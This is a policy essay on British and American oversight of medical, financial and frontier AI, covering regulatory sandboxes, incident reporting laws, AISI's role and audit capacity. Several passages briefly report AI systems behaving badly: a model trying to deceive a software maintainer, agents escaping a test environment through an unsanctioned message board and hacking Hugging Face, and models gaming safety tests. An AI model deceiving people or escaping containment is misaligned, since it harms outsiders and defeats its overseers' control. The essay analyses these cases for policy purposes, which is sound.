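In Britain, software with a medical purpose counts as a medical device. The manufacturer's statement of intended purpose determines the product's risk class and how much evidence it needs. For the riskier classes, an approved body (an organisation authorised to certify devices) checks that evidence. According to experts who advise the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), nobody verifies the manufacturer's statement when a device in the lowest class, Class I, enters the market.

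In spring 2024 the MHRA set up the AI Airlock to find out where these rules don't suit AI well. The Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies try out products under controlled conditions with a regulator's advice. It doesn't approve the products. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes three kinds of test. In a simulation workshop, experts discuss how a product would be used. The company also runs the software on a computer away from patients, and then staff try it in a hospital. In the pilot's hospital tests, the software ran alongside doctors on real, anonymised data, but nobody used its output to treat patients.

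The pilot accepted five of 40 applicants, and four finished. One of them, AutoMedica, built a tool that answers medical questions by looking up official British clinical guidelines. The company asked it 436 questions and found no invented answers, compared with 23 from a model without the lookup. The lookup clearly helped, but a tool that invents one answer in every 150 would still have about a one in 18 chance of passing the same test without a mistake. If doctors asked that tool 3,000 questions a day, they would get about 20 invented answers a day. The MHRA warned that such errors may be rare in testing and recommended monitoring for them after release.

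The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products, chosen from 51 applications. Its most useful result came from TORTUS, a tool that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), the manufacturer tested two safety features, first in a virtual setting and then in the background of real clinical work. The feature that removes invented statements worked in both settings. The other, which blocks instructions meant to push the tool beyond its job, worked well in the virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, because users weren't trying to manipulate the tool.

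Without active guardrails, about 39% of real notes showed some sign that the tool had gone beyond its intended purpose, which might mean moving from recording the conversation towards advising on a diagnosis. With guardrails on, the share was 20%. The first feature presumably accounts for most of the difference, since the second did so little in real use. These figures count possible departures, and most of them may have been harmless. But a tool that starts suggesting diagnoses may belong in a higher risk class, with stricter checks, even if its manufacturer never meant to change it.

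MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* explains that the companies carried out all the virtual and real-world tests themselves and analysed the results, which is an important weakness in the Airlock's evidence. In the pilot, MHRA staff didn't see the test data or the companies' technical files. AutoMedica's perfect score therefore deserves more caution than the finding that a TORTUS safety feature failed, because TORTUS's manufacturer had no reason to invent a failure.

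### Monitoring after release

Manufacturers often rely on a doctor to catch the software's mistakes. The second Airlock report treats this safeguard as one that can weaken over time. In real use, TORTUS had a precision of 0.989, or about one wrong item in 90. A doctor who finds nothing wrong in 50 notes may read the next 50 less closely, so as the tool improves, the doctor becomes more likely to miss the errors that remain.

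Newton's Tree, a company that monitors AI in hospitals, looked for this effect during the pilot. Its dashboard tracked the quality of the chest X-rays entering an AI system, the pattern of the system's results, and how often staff agreed with them. Agreement stayed fairly steady at hospitals in Leeds but rose over time in Glasgow. The MHRA took the rise as a possible sign that staff were relying on the AI too much. The readers in Leeds were three radiographers with more than ten years' experience each and one trainee, all working office hours. Glasgow had four trainees, who did some of their reading at night.

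The study covered only eight readers and the analysis was unfinished, so one person could have produced the Glasgow trend. Rising agreement might also mean that the trainees were learning when to trust the system. Checking how often they accepted its wrong answers would help distinguish between these explanations. The dashboard is still valuable because it shows a hospital where to look for problems before a patient is harmed.

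Someone also has to decide how large a change should trigger action. With a million X-rays, a statistician could detect a fall in accuracy too small to alter anyone's treatment, while a serious fall could look like chance in data from a few dozen patients with a rare eye disease. A good overall score can also conceal poor results for some patients, such as those with dark skin, so DeepX Health, which makes a tool for spotting skin cancer, used the Airlock to study how to check performance on different skin tones. The MHRA concluded that thresholds should reflect what matters clinically, but it hasn't worked out what they should be for each kind of product.

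British regulation may move further towards monitoring. The MHRA set up an independent commission on healthcare AI in 2025. Of the 761 responses to its call for evidence, 73% disagreed that the existing framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). In September 2026 the commission recommended that new AI models start under close supervision and earn fuller authorisation through their record in real use. It also wants continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers, and the government will respond formally, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the National Health Service has the staff and systems to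 do the monitoring. She is probably right, since monitoring can't protect patients if staff have no time to read the results.

### Approving updates in advance

Software companies often update their products, but a regulator's approval applies to the version it examined. If every change needs a new application, a manufacturer may leave a known fault in place for months. But the product can gradually become very different from the approved version if companies never have to reapply.

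The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles changes to AI-enabled devices with a "predetermined change control plan". Ropes & Gray's *FDA finalizes guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled device* (2024) explains that the manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device, and can later make the changes the plan covers without applying again. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan has three parts: the changes, the method for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their effects. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

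For a skin cancer tool, the planned change might be to retrain the software on more pictures of dark skin. The method would specify where the pictures come from, which ones the company keeps back for testing, and what score the new version must reach for each skin tone. The assessment would cover the risk that the tool gets better for one group and worse for another, and how the company would detect this.

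The Airlock explored similar plans in Britain. One covered an NHS England tool that summarises a patient's stay in hospital, and it included changes to the tool's instructions, reference data, monitoring and underlying AI model. The team tracks how often the tool invents or omits facts, and an update goes ahead only if the new version meets the thresholds on those same measures. This design is sensible because evidence from real use then determines what the manufacturer may do next.

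A start-up's plan is harder to write when another company supplies the model, because the supplier may alter or retire it for reasons unrelated to medicine. NHS England's plan classes a new model as a major or minor change depending on whether it comes from the same family as the old one and reasons in a similar way. That is a reasonable first guess, but the start-up would still have to repeat its tests, because two versions from one family can behave differently on hospital notes.

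Some important changes leave the software as it is. If a hospital stops asking doctors to confirm the skin cancer tool's results, for example, its errors reach patients directly. The MHRA therefore recommends judging a change by its effect on the product's use and risk.

Draft British rules would let manufacturers use such plans with an approved body's agreement, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK medical devices regulations*. In *MHRA publishes draft statutory instrument*, Emergo by UL expects the rules to take effect in early 2027 at the earliest. They won't cover Class I devices, since no approved body oversees those.

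### Live tests with bank customers

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, has gone further than the Airlock by letting firms try their AI systems on real customers. These trials, part of its AI Live Testing scheme, take place in a controlled part of the live market. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of about five to ten firms each and promised to publish an evaluation.

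The first group consists of Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. The FCA and its technical partner, Advai, help them work out how to evaluate a system, monitor it once it is live and manage the risks. The second group, which began testing in April 2026, consists of Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds, Palindrome and UBS (Retail Banker International, 2026). They are testing uses such as investment guidance, checks for money laundering, and AI agents that make payments.

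Live testing is easier to defend in a bank than in a hospital, because a bank can often refund a customer. Live testing also reveals things that a background test can't, such as whether people follow the AI's advice. But some financial harm is hard to undo. A customer who moves a pension into the wrong investment may not find out for years, long after a trial of several months has ended.

The FCA (2026) plans to publish its evaluation of the scheme in the first quarter of 2027, and a separate report on good and poor practice before then. The evaluation will be most useful if it includes failures and the number of customers they affected. Even then, firms that volunteer to test under a regulator's supervision are probably more careful than the rest of the market. In 2026 MPs on the Treasury Committee accused financial regulators of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, as Computer Weekly reported,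 and a scheme with 15 volunteers only partly answers that criticism.

Many people also get financial guidance from AI tools that banks don't provide. Financial Institutions News (2026) cites a finding that around 26% of British adults use general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, usually without realising that the tools are unregulated and leave them no recourse if the advice is wrong.

### How incident reports become evidence

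If a doctor notices that the note-taking tool has left out a patient's penicillin allergy, the doctor can report it to the MHRA through the Yellow Card scheme, which is also open to patients. Manufacturers report through a separate system. A single report shows that the failure can happen. To learn why it happened, someone has to find out which version of the tool was running, how clear the recording was, and whether the doctor had edited the note. If other hospitals report the same omission, the regulator can look for a common cause and get the manufacturer to fix it or warn every user.

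Investigators can't calculate a failure rate from the number of reports alone. Ten reports could come from a thousand notes or from ten million, and a tool may have few reports because its users don't bother to file them. Investigators therefore also need monitoring data on how much people use the tool, and ideally a sample of notes that someone has checked against the recordings.

The Airlock pilot found that users and manufacturers didn't use the British reporting systems enough. Some participants worried that doctors might instead report every disagreement with an AI system, making the serious cases hard to find. It was also unclear who should act when a dashboard flagged a problem, since the hospital and the manufacturer might each expect the other to. The September commission wants the public to be able to look up adverse incidents involving a particular device, which would let hospitals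 learn from each other's incidents.

California and New York have created separate duties for the developers of frontier models.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
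| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" of one of four kinds | A "critical safety incident", which the final law defines much as California does |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What others can learn | Yearly summary without names, starting in 2027; the reports themselves are exempt from public records law | Yearly reports by the new office |

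California's four kinds of incident are fairly extreme. The first is tampering with or stealing a model's weights in a way that leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. The third is a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This fourth kind requires no injury, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

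AISI's July 2026 accident probably fell outside all four categories of reportable incident. Nobody was hurt, and Anthropic's model tried to deceive a software maintainer, not Anthropic. That same month, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. This is a closer case, but only if the agents deceived OpenAI and showed the higher risk. Testers learned a great deal from both events, but a developer could reasonably have concluded that it didn't have to report either. Aviation regulators take near misses more seriously. American pilots can report theirs confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons with the industry.

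New York's three-day deadline gives officials a better chance than California's 15-day one to warn other developers while a danger is spreading. But three days is rarely enough to establish a cause, so the first reports will often be incomplete or wrong, and the office will need to ask for updates. Developers could also gain time by investigating slowly, because the deadline runs from when they "determine" that an incident occurred. California's deadline allows for a fuller account, and its 24-hour rule covers the most urgent cases. But its yearly summary, which omits names, will come too late to help a competitor whose model has the same flaw. California can pass reports to other government bodies sooner, but it would do more good by promptly sending developers a technical warning with the company's name removed.

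Neither law would normally cover the missing allergy, even if the patient died. The death would be a matter for the medical regulator, and the company that made the underlying model and the makers of other hospital tools built on it might never hear about it.

### Has AISI paid enough attention to context?

In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research charity, argued in *Safety first?* that Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) was testing the wrong thing, or at least not testing enough, because tests of a model can't show that products built on it are safe. The paper gave three reasons for this. Developers can game the tests. Small changes after a test can alter a model's behaviour, so the version people use may differ from the one AISI tested. Most fundamentally, safety depends on who uses a product, where they use it, and how it changes what they do.

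The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted AISI to work with sector regulators on ways of testing products in particular settings. It also wanted AISI and the regulators to have legal powers to obtain models and block unsafe releases. Its fuller study, *Under the radar?* (2024), drew on interviews with 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society. The charity accepted that model tests were useful for exploring risks, and called for monitoring and incident reports alongside them.

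The Airlock has since produced good evidence for the charity's main point. The TORTUS feature that failed to help in real use had passed a test with hostile instructions, the kind of test AISI specialises in. Such tests still matter because some users will be hostile, but they reveal little about whether a feature will help a well-meaning doctor.

AISI accepted part of the argument. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, published in November 2024, it wrote that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorsed a model as safe. It later set up a Societal Resilience Team to monitor how people use frontier AI in different settings and to develop proposals that regulators and others could use, according to its trends report.

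AISI's closest link with a sector regulator seems to be in finance. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which proved the best at hacking of all the models it had evaluated. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reported that the heads of the Bank of England and the Treasury were due to discuss the threat to banks the following week. In May the Bank, the Treasury and the FCA warned firms that frontier models could already outdo a skilled human attacker, and told them to find and fix weaknesses faster. MLex's *UK financial services firms warned of frontier AI cyber risks* (2026) linked the warning to British tests of Mythos and GPT-5.5. According to the Bank's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)*, it started a forum in July where major institutions share what they learn from using frontier AI for cyber defence, and the FCA, the Treasury and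 the National Cyber Security Centre take part.

People who know the sector are making real use of model tests there, and banks are safer as a result. But that work deals with criminals who use AI to attack banks, while the charity was asking about the AI that a bank or hospital chooses to use. AISI has little visible role in that second area. The MHRA's description of the Airlock's expert committee names the health service, the data protection regulator and several other bodies, but not AISI. The FCA gets its technical help from Advai. AISI also still lacks the legal powers the charity wanted for it.

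AISI would be unwise to test hospital products itself, because it has few staff to spare and the MHRA knows far more about clinics. It could instead help the MHRA with narrower problems, such as how to tell whether an AI grader is reliable, which was a difficulty in both phases of the Airlock. AISI could also warn the MHRA when a new version of a model behaves differently from the version used in an approved device. The MHRA could act on the warning because it has powers over unsafe medical devices, whereas AISI has no equivalent powers over models.

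## Risks and evidence that no institution is responsible for

AISI's lack of legal powers is one of several gaps in British oversight. In November 2026, the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in how Britain deals with frontier AI (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

### The committee's ten gaps

According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee began on 13 October by hearing former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain the safety concerns that had led them to leave. It then questioned current staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, followed by AISI and government officials. The report came out just five weeks later.

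The cause of a gap affects which remedy could work, but the committee doesn't sort the gaps by cause. For some gaps, nobody has the power to act. For others, somebody could produce the evidence but has too little reason to pay for it. For the rest, the evidence exists but doesn't reach the people who could use it. Several gaps have more than one cause, so the table gives the main one.

| Gap | Main cause | Closest rule elsewhere |
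|---|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | Power | Developers set their own thresholds, but the EU's AI Office can challenge the outcome |
| No legal right of access to models | Power | The European Commission can demand the access that a company's employees have |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Payment | Illinois requires yearly audits from 2028 |
| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | Power | California requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
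| No proof of safety before release | Payment | The EU requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks |
| No compulsory incident reports | Lost evidence | California and New York set deadlines for reports |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | Power | The Commission can request a withdrawal and fine a company that refuses |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Power | The EU can order a model off its market but can't recall copies |
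| Weak liability and redress | Payment | California can fine developers, which doesn't compensate the people harmed |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Lost evidence | Illinois protects safety staff who report serious dangers |

The committee recommends action on every gap and thinks five approaches may be needed together: targeted laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. A targeted law suits incident reporting, because Parliament can say what it wants reported and by when. A general duty to prevent harm would make developers look for dangers that Parliament hasn't thought of, but it would also be vague, like the ban on "unreasonable" risk that New York dropped.

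The government's closest thing to a reply came on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It sets out four guardrails that Andy Burnham wants other countries to adopt during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

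These overlap with much of the committee's list, as its chair, Liam Byrne, told Burnham the same day. But they don't include liability, whistleblowers or a legal right of access to models. Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and asked companies to cooperate. The bill he promised to pass is about cyber security and mainly requires essential services, data centres and IT providers to report attacks on themselves.

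A formal reply should come by mid-January 2027, since governments normally have two months to answer a committee. It may be late, since the government's response to another parliamentary report on AI was due on 14 November and had not appeared by 1 December, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

Ministers have a reason for moving slowly. In April, Narayan told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the government thinks the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, while AISI gathers evidence about the most serious risks. By September the position had loosened a little, and Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Regulating at the point of use makes sense for a hospital's note-taking tool, because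 the MHRA knows hospitals, but it works badly when the user is the company that built the model.

### Models at work before anyone can buy them

Suppose a developer finishes training a new model in March, uses it to write code and run experiments, and puts it on sale in September. During those six months the model may be more capable than anything on the market, and no customer, journalist or regulator has seen it.

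The company would write about two summaries of the risks and send them to California. A developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice would run lighter tests at points it had chosen. The American framework provides for testing up to 30 days before release, so officials might first see the model in August. AISI could see the model earlier if the company invited it. None of these institutions could make the company disconnect the model from the internet in April.

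Consumer law and contracts offer little help in cases like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which had not bought OpenAI's agents or agreed to take part in their test. In a letter published by the House of Commons (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, noted that the agents had escaped the test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. She asked Narayan which reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

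Companies also use models to build other models. If a model helps write its successor's training data or monitoring software, a fault could pass from one to the other before an outsider examines either. In the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, raised the prospect of AI building more capable AI without human involvement. They were highly uncertain, but believed that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them.

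There is a decent case for having left developers' internal use of models alone until now. Developers run a great many experiments, most of them harmless, and requiring an inspector to approve each one would stop the research without making anyone much safer. Companies also have their own reasons to contain a model that could damage their systems or leak their secrets. In 2023, when models could do little without a person directing them, a government with only a handful of specialists was right to look first at products sold to the public.

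That case is much weaker after July. The harm now reaches outsiders, who don't benefit from the research and can't protect themselves by refusing to use the product. A rule could also be limited to experiments in which a highly capable model can reach the internet or change the software that monitors it. It could require the company to confine the model, watch it live and report escapes. AISI adopted similar controls for its own tests after its accident, so they are evidently practical, at least for an organisation of its size.

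Burnham suggested going further by using independent experts "potentially embedded within the AI labs". They could observe what happens during the months that a pre-release test doesn't cover. They would need permission to report what they saw, because without it they would in effect be extra staff for the company.

The committee notes that companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside Britain's legal reach. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British rule on internal use could cover an important part of the industry. Google might respond by moving its riskiest work abroad, which is a reason to seek an international agreement but hardly justifies having no British rule in the meantime.

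Some of the other gaps in power are easier to defend than others. Britain chose to rely on voluntary access to models, which looked reasonable until the interruption in September. It makes sense that AISI can't halt a release, because developers might tell its testers less if a bad result could stop one. Another public body could hold that power, but none has such a power written for frontier models.

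The lack of an official risk threshold is partly excusable while the risks are so hard to quantify, but the committee is right that a government accountable to Parliament should decide how much risk is acceptable. The risk from irreversible releases is the hardest to blame on British neglect, because the government could forbid a British company to publish a model's weights but has little hope of stopping people from downloading a Chinese model.

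Regulators would also need people to use any new powers. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that touch AI. In February 2026, regulators warned MPs that powers alone would not be enough. Britain's best testers work at AISI, separate from the bodies with legal authority. The Joint Committee on Human Rights says in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that no single body coordinates the regulators.

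### Who pays to check AI in poorer countries?

Developers can hire independent auditors and prove their models safe before release, but they have too little reason to pay for it. Liability for accidents could give them more reason. But the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the firms that deploy their systems. The start-up behind the note-taking tool might therefore have to compensate a patient for a fault that only the model's developer could have found.

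Money for scrutiny is scarcest in poorer countries. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of AI systems from the past decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Researchers have counted 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

Both write for the Eticas Foundation, which carries out such audits and would gain from a rule requiring more of them. Its past audits are still the best evidence available on what happens when somebody audits a system. In an unnamed Latin American country, Eticas audited a system that scores 3.9 million children to help local offices decide which need attention. The system draws on 280 variables, including school, census and criminal records.

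The ministry's headline accuracy figure was 0.94, the probability that the system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who is later separated from their family than to a randomly chosen child who isn't. But a caseworker needs to know how the system performs at the threshold for raising an alert, where it flagged 73% of the children who were later separated.

Separation is rare, affecting about 3 children in every 1,000, and the system flags the 5% with the highest scores. Among 10,000 children, it would flag 500, of whom about 22 would later be separated and roughly 478 would not. It would miss about 8 of the 30 children who were later separated. The list could be useful if a flag leads to an offer of help, but it could do real damage if officials treat a flag as evidence against the parents.

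The auditors also found that the system predicted the wrong outcome. Its designers had chosen to predict separation from the family because the model could predict it best, although many abused children never enter the programmes that separate children from their families. The system also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, even though its training data included no one of that age. The kind of test that safety institutes run on frontier models would not have revealed any of these problems.

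Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never released it. The foundation assumes the system is still running.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame the general lack of scrutiny on funders. They estimate that dedicated funding for AI in international development totals $350 million to $600 million a year, mostly from about a dozen institutions. To their knowledge, none of these institutions requires independent evaluation as a condition of funding. The World Bank's framework for social and environmental safeguards doesn't mention AI.

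That estimate covers spending on AI projects. If funders set aside 5% of it for audits, they would have at least $17.5 million a year. That would pay for nearly 60 audits a year at $300,000 each, the lowest price Brundage and colleagues gave for a frontier audit. Eticas describes its own engagements as small and its budgets as modest, so the same money could pay for more audits of that kind.

Money wouldn't solve every problem. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana and couldn't get access to it. Foreign donors also have no say over the money governments spend on AI from their own budgets. Brazil's national plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, with less than 0.5% for oversight and governance. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want the same conditions in public contracts and national budgets, but a ministry that suppressed one audit has little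 reason to volunteer for another.

They also criticise safety institutes for concentrating on frontier models and having no mandate to monitor systems already in use. This is overstated for AISI, which has a team that studies how people use frontier AI. But no British institute could sensibly take responsibility for a children's service in South America. The institutes' focus is a defensible use of a small staff, as is the largest AI safety donor's decision to concentrate on catastrophic risks.

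The development funders are much harder to defend, because they have already chosen the country and paid for the system. They can fairly argue that a small pilot shouldn't carry the cost of a full audit. A light check is probably enough for one project Eticas assessed, which uses photographs to identify diseased cashew crops in Ghana. But a system that affects how the state treats millions of children needs a fuller evaluation, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard themselves ask for evaluation in proportion to a system's power over people.

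### The price of testing with people

Studies with human participants are hard to fund, even in rich countries. The uplift study on pathogens needs laboratory space, supervisors and more participants than one might expect.

Suppose that 10% of amateurs can complete the laboratory tasks using only a search engine. By a standard statistical calculation, a study needs about 200 people in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting that a model doubles this rate, and about 60 in each group if the model triples it. A company that sets a cautious threshold therefore needs more than three times as many participants as a company that sets a laxer one.

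If each participant cost $5,000, which is only a guess, the larger study would cost $2 million. The average grant from the AI companies' joint fund, about $450,000, would pay for 90 participants, too few to detect even a tripling reliably. Small studies often miss real effects, and a developer can present the lack of a statistically significant result as reassuring.

Full studies take too long to require for every release, so AISI's tiered approach sensibly reserves them for models that look worrying in quicker tests.

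Developers could also save money by sharing a study. Five developers testing separately would need about 2,000 people, but only about 1,200 if they shared one control group that used only the web. However, no single company has a strong reason to organise a shared study, and each would have to let its competitors see how its model did.

### Results that governments keep secret

Some tests have already been paid for, but only the people involved can use the results. CAISSI's unpublished reports are one example, and the Trump administration has also refused to release information about its framework for testing new models.

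Suppose American testers find that a new model is unusually good at breaking into hospital software. The developer and selected officials are told, and the developer can add safeguards. But a hospital deciding which repairs to make first doesn't know that the danger has grown, and a rival developer doesn't know to look for the same ability. AISI may spend two of its few weeks with the model rediscovering that ability.

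Officials have good reasons to withhold test questions and attack details, and to classify the benchmark of cyber ability. Those reasons don't apply to the model's name, the test date, the kinds of danger examined, the access testers had, or whether the developer changed anything afterwards. Publishing those facts would at least let a hospital or a foreign institute know whom to ask.

The secrecy of the framework itself is harder to justify. Its rules determine which models officials examine and who may see the results. Officials could publish the procedure and withhold the threshold if they fear that developers would design models to stay just below it. While the whole document remains secret, Congress and the public can't tell whether American agencies have overlooked a danger or decided it wasn't worth their time.

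Britain handled its latest warning better. AISI's directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and the government published the letter the next day. Publication was still the government's choice, and it suited a prime minister who was about to call for international action.

Companies also withhold evidence. At the hearing, Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied by describing his talks with AI companies. Some of the redactions may have protected real secrets, but readers can't tell whether they did.

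A funder or regulator can reduce the problem by deciding, before anyone knows the result, what will be made public. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recommend requiring publication in the contract, and their own work shows why. The Inter-American Development Bank published Eticas's audit of Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when patients may be getting worse. Among patients aged 18 to 39, about 68% of its positive predictions were right for men and only 39% for women, though these figures come from fewer than 3,000 records at one hospital. Any hospital using the system can now check for this gap, while offices that use the children's scoring system have had no such warning.

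Medicine offers some evidence that early disclosure changes what people learn. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a study of large, publicly funded heart trials, which found that the share reporting a positive result fell from 57% to 8% after researchers had to register their plans. Other changes in research over those years may explain part of the fall. A similar register for uplift studies would make it harder for a developer to run two studies and report only the one with the better result.

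The committee's two remaining gaps, incident reports and whistleblowers, also concern evidence that someone already has. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Those reports come from victims, who can describe the damage but often can't tell which model the attacker used or how it got past the safeguards. The developer may have that information in its logs, but no British law written for frontier AI requires developers to disclose it.

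The committee's inquiry relied on people who had resigned. British law already protects workers who report certain dangers to health or safety, but an employee who reveals that a company ignored its own voluntary framework may not be reporting a breach of any law. Limited resources are a weak reason for leaving either gap open. A government needs some staff to read the reports and investigate the complaints, but it can start without building a laboratory, recruiting hundreds of amateurs or deciding how much risk is acceptable.

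## Proposals for dividing the work

Several groups of researchers have proposed rules for deciding which institution should do which part of AI assurance. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked for a rule by studying how other dangerous industries divide inspections between officials and private firms. They first titled their paper *Public vs Private Bodies* and later renamed it *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*.

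### A rule from nine regulated industries

Stein and colleagues compared eight American inspection regimes and one European one, asking who designs each inspection, who collects the evidence and who judges it. The regimes cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors.

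Their rule has three steps. A government first asks how critical an inspection is. It is critical if a failure could badly hurt outsiders, if nobody understands the risk well, if the company's claims are expensive to verify, or if the inspector must see sensitive information. Critical inspections should go to a public body or to inspectors it appoints. Next, the government asks who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access for the job. If a great many inspections are needed and they involve little sensitive information, private firms can do them more efficiently. Finally, the government matches each job to the kind of inspector whose strengths suit it.

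American officials help design, carry out and judge inspections of aircraft and of nuclear cybersecurity, where an accident could be catastrophic. This supports the first step. Radio devices illustrate the second step, because they do little harm when they fail and there are far too many for officials to test. Private firms collect and judge the evidence on them, and the government checks the firms. Private auditors also do most of the work on company accounts.

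For the third step, the researchers rely more on earlier studies of auditors. Public bodies are independent but slow to hire, while firms chosen by the company they audit can expand quickly but have a reason to be lenient. The right match can also change, as it did in aviation and medicine, where officials learned enough from years of access to write standard guidance and private auditors could then take over some of the work.

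Under the rule, public bodies would run the AI tests that concern critical risks and require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms, under public oversight, would examine a developer's management and security, and run standard tests through an ordinary interface.

The researchers acknowledge that their nine cases show how governments divide the work, but not whether the division prevents accidents. They scored each industry from 1 to 3 on up to seven factors and averaged the results. Nuclear cybersecurity scored highest, at 2.66, and company accounts and radio devices scored lowest, at 1.43. Advanced AI scored between 1.7 and 2.86, a range that runs from just above financial securities to above nuclear cybersecurity. The rule is therefore most useful to a government that has already decided how dangerous AI is. The accidents of July 2026, when models attacked outsiders during tests,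 are a good reason to choose a score near the top.

### How many officials would it take?

To estimate the public staff needed, Stein and colleagues divided the number of officials who inspect each industry by that industry's revenue. They then scaled the result to the American generative AI industry's 2024 revenue of about $25 billion.

| Industry | Officials who inspect it | Equivalent for a $25 billion AI industry |
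|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250 to 2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600 to 900 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250 to 400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100 to 200 |
| Securities, radio devices and company accounts | 30 or fewer each | Under 30 each |

They concluded that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public AI inspectors if the risks remain high. They admitted that revenue is a poor guide to the number of inspections. If the industry's revenue rose to $100 billion, the aviation ratio would give about 2,900 officials, even if the same companies released the same number of models.

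A second calculation avoids this problem. The researchers asked 11 specialists how much work it would take to audit one model. The specialists estimated that, if the risks were high, four kinds of in-depth test would each occupy 10 to 100 people for a month. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading laboratories now release a model about every two months. Testing every release that thoroughly would take 20 to 200 full-time people per developer, or 100 to 1,000 for five developers. This estimate is also in the hundreds, though many releases are minor and need less testing.

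AISI's technical team has just over 100 people, which is at the bottom of this range, and they also do research and build software. Brundage and colleagues thought that all the specialised nonprofits and government institutes together had only a few hundred people evaluating frontier AI. One large country that followed the recommendation would need about as many people as the whole field had at the start of 2026. Hiring existing evaluators would add little to overall capacity, so the country would have to train new ones.

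### Who should design the tests?

Before anyone runs a test, someone has to choose which danger to test for, write the tasks and decide how to score them. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers who should do this. Stein and two of his co-authors on the earlier paper also worked on this one, so it isn't independent support for the earlier paper.

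It describes four ways to design a test. A safety institute can do it alone, which protects secrets and keeps the institute independent of companies, but is expensive and gives no one else practice in designing tests. It can hire contractors, such as virologists, and use some of its time to coordinate them. It can give grants to outside teams, who can try riskier ideas and repeat each other's work, though officials then see less of how each test was developed. Or the developer can design the test. It knows the model best and can work cheaply, but it has a reason to make the test easy.

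Thurnherr and colleagues choose between these approaches using criteria about the danger and the testing method. For the danger, they ask how rare the necessary expertise is, how secret the information is, how urgent the test is, and whether the test's designer has good reasons to want the harm prevented. For the method, they ask how much access to the model the designer needs, what the work costs, which technical skills it requires, and how easily an outsider could verify that the test works.

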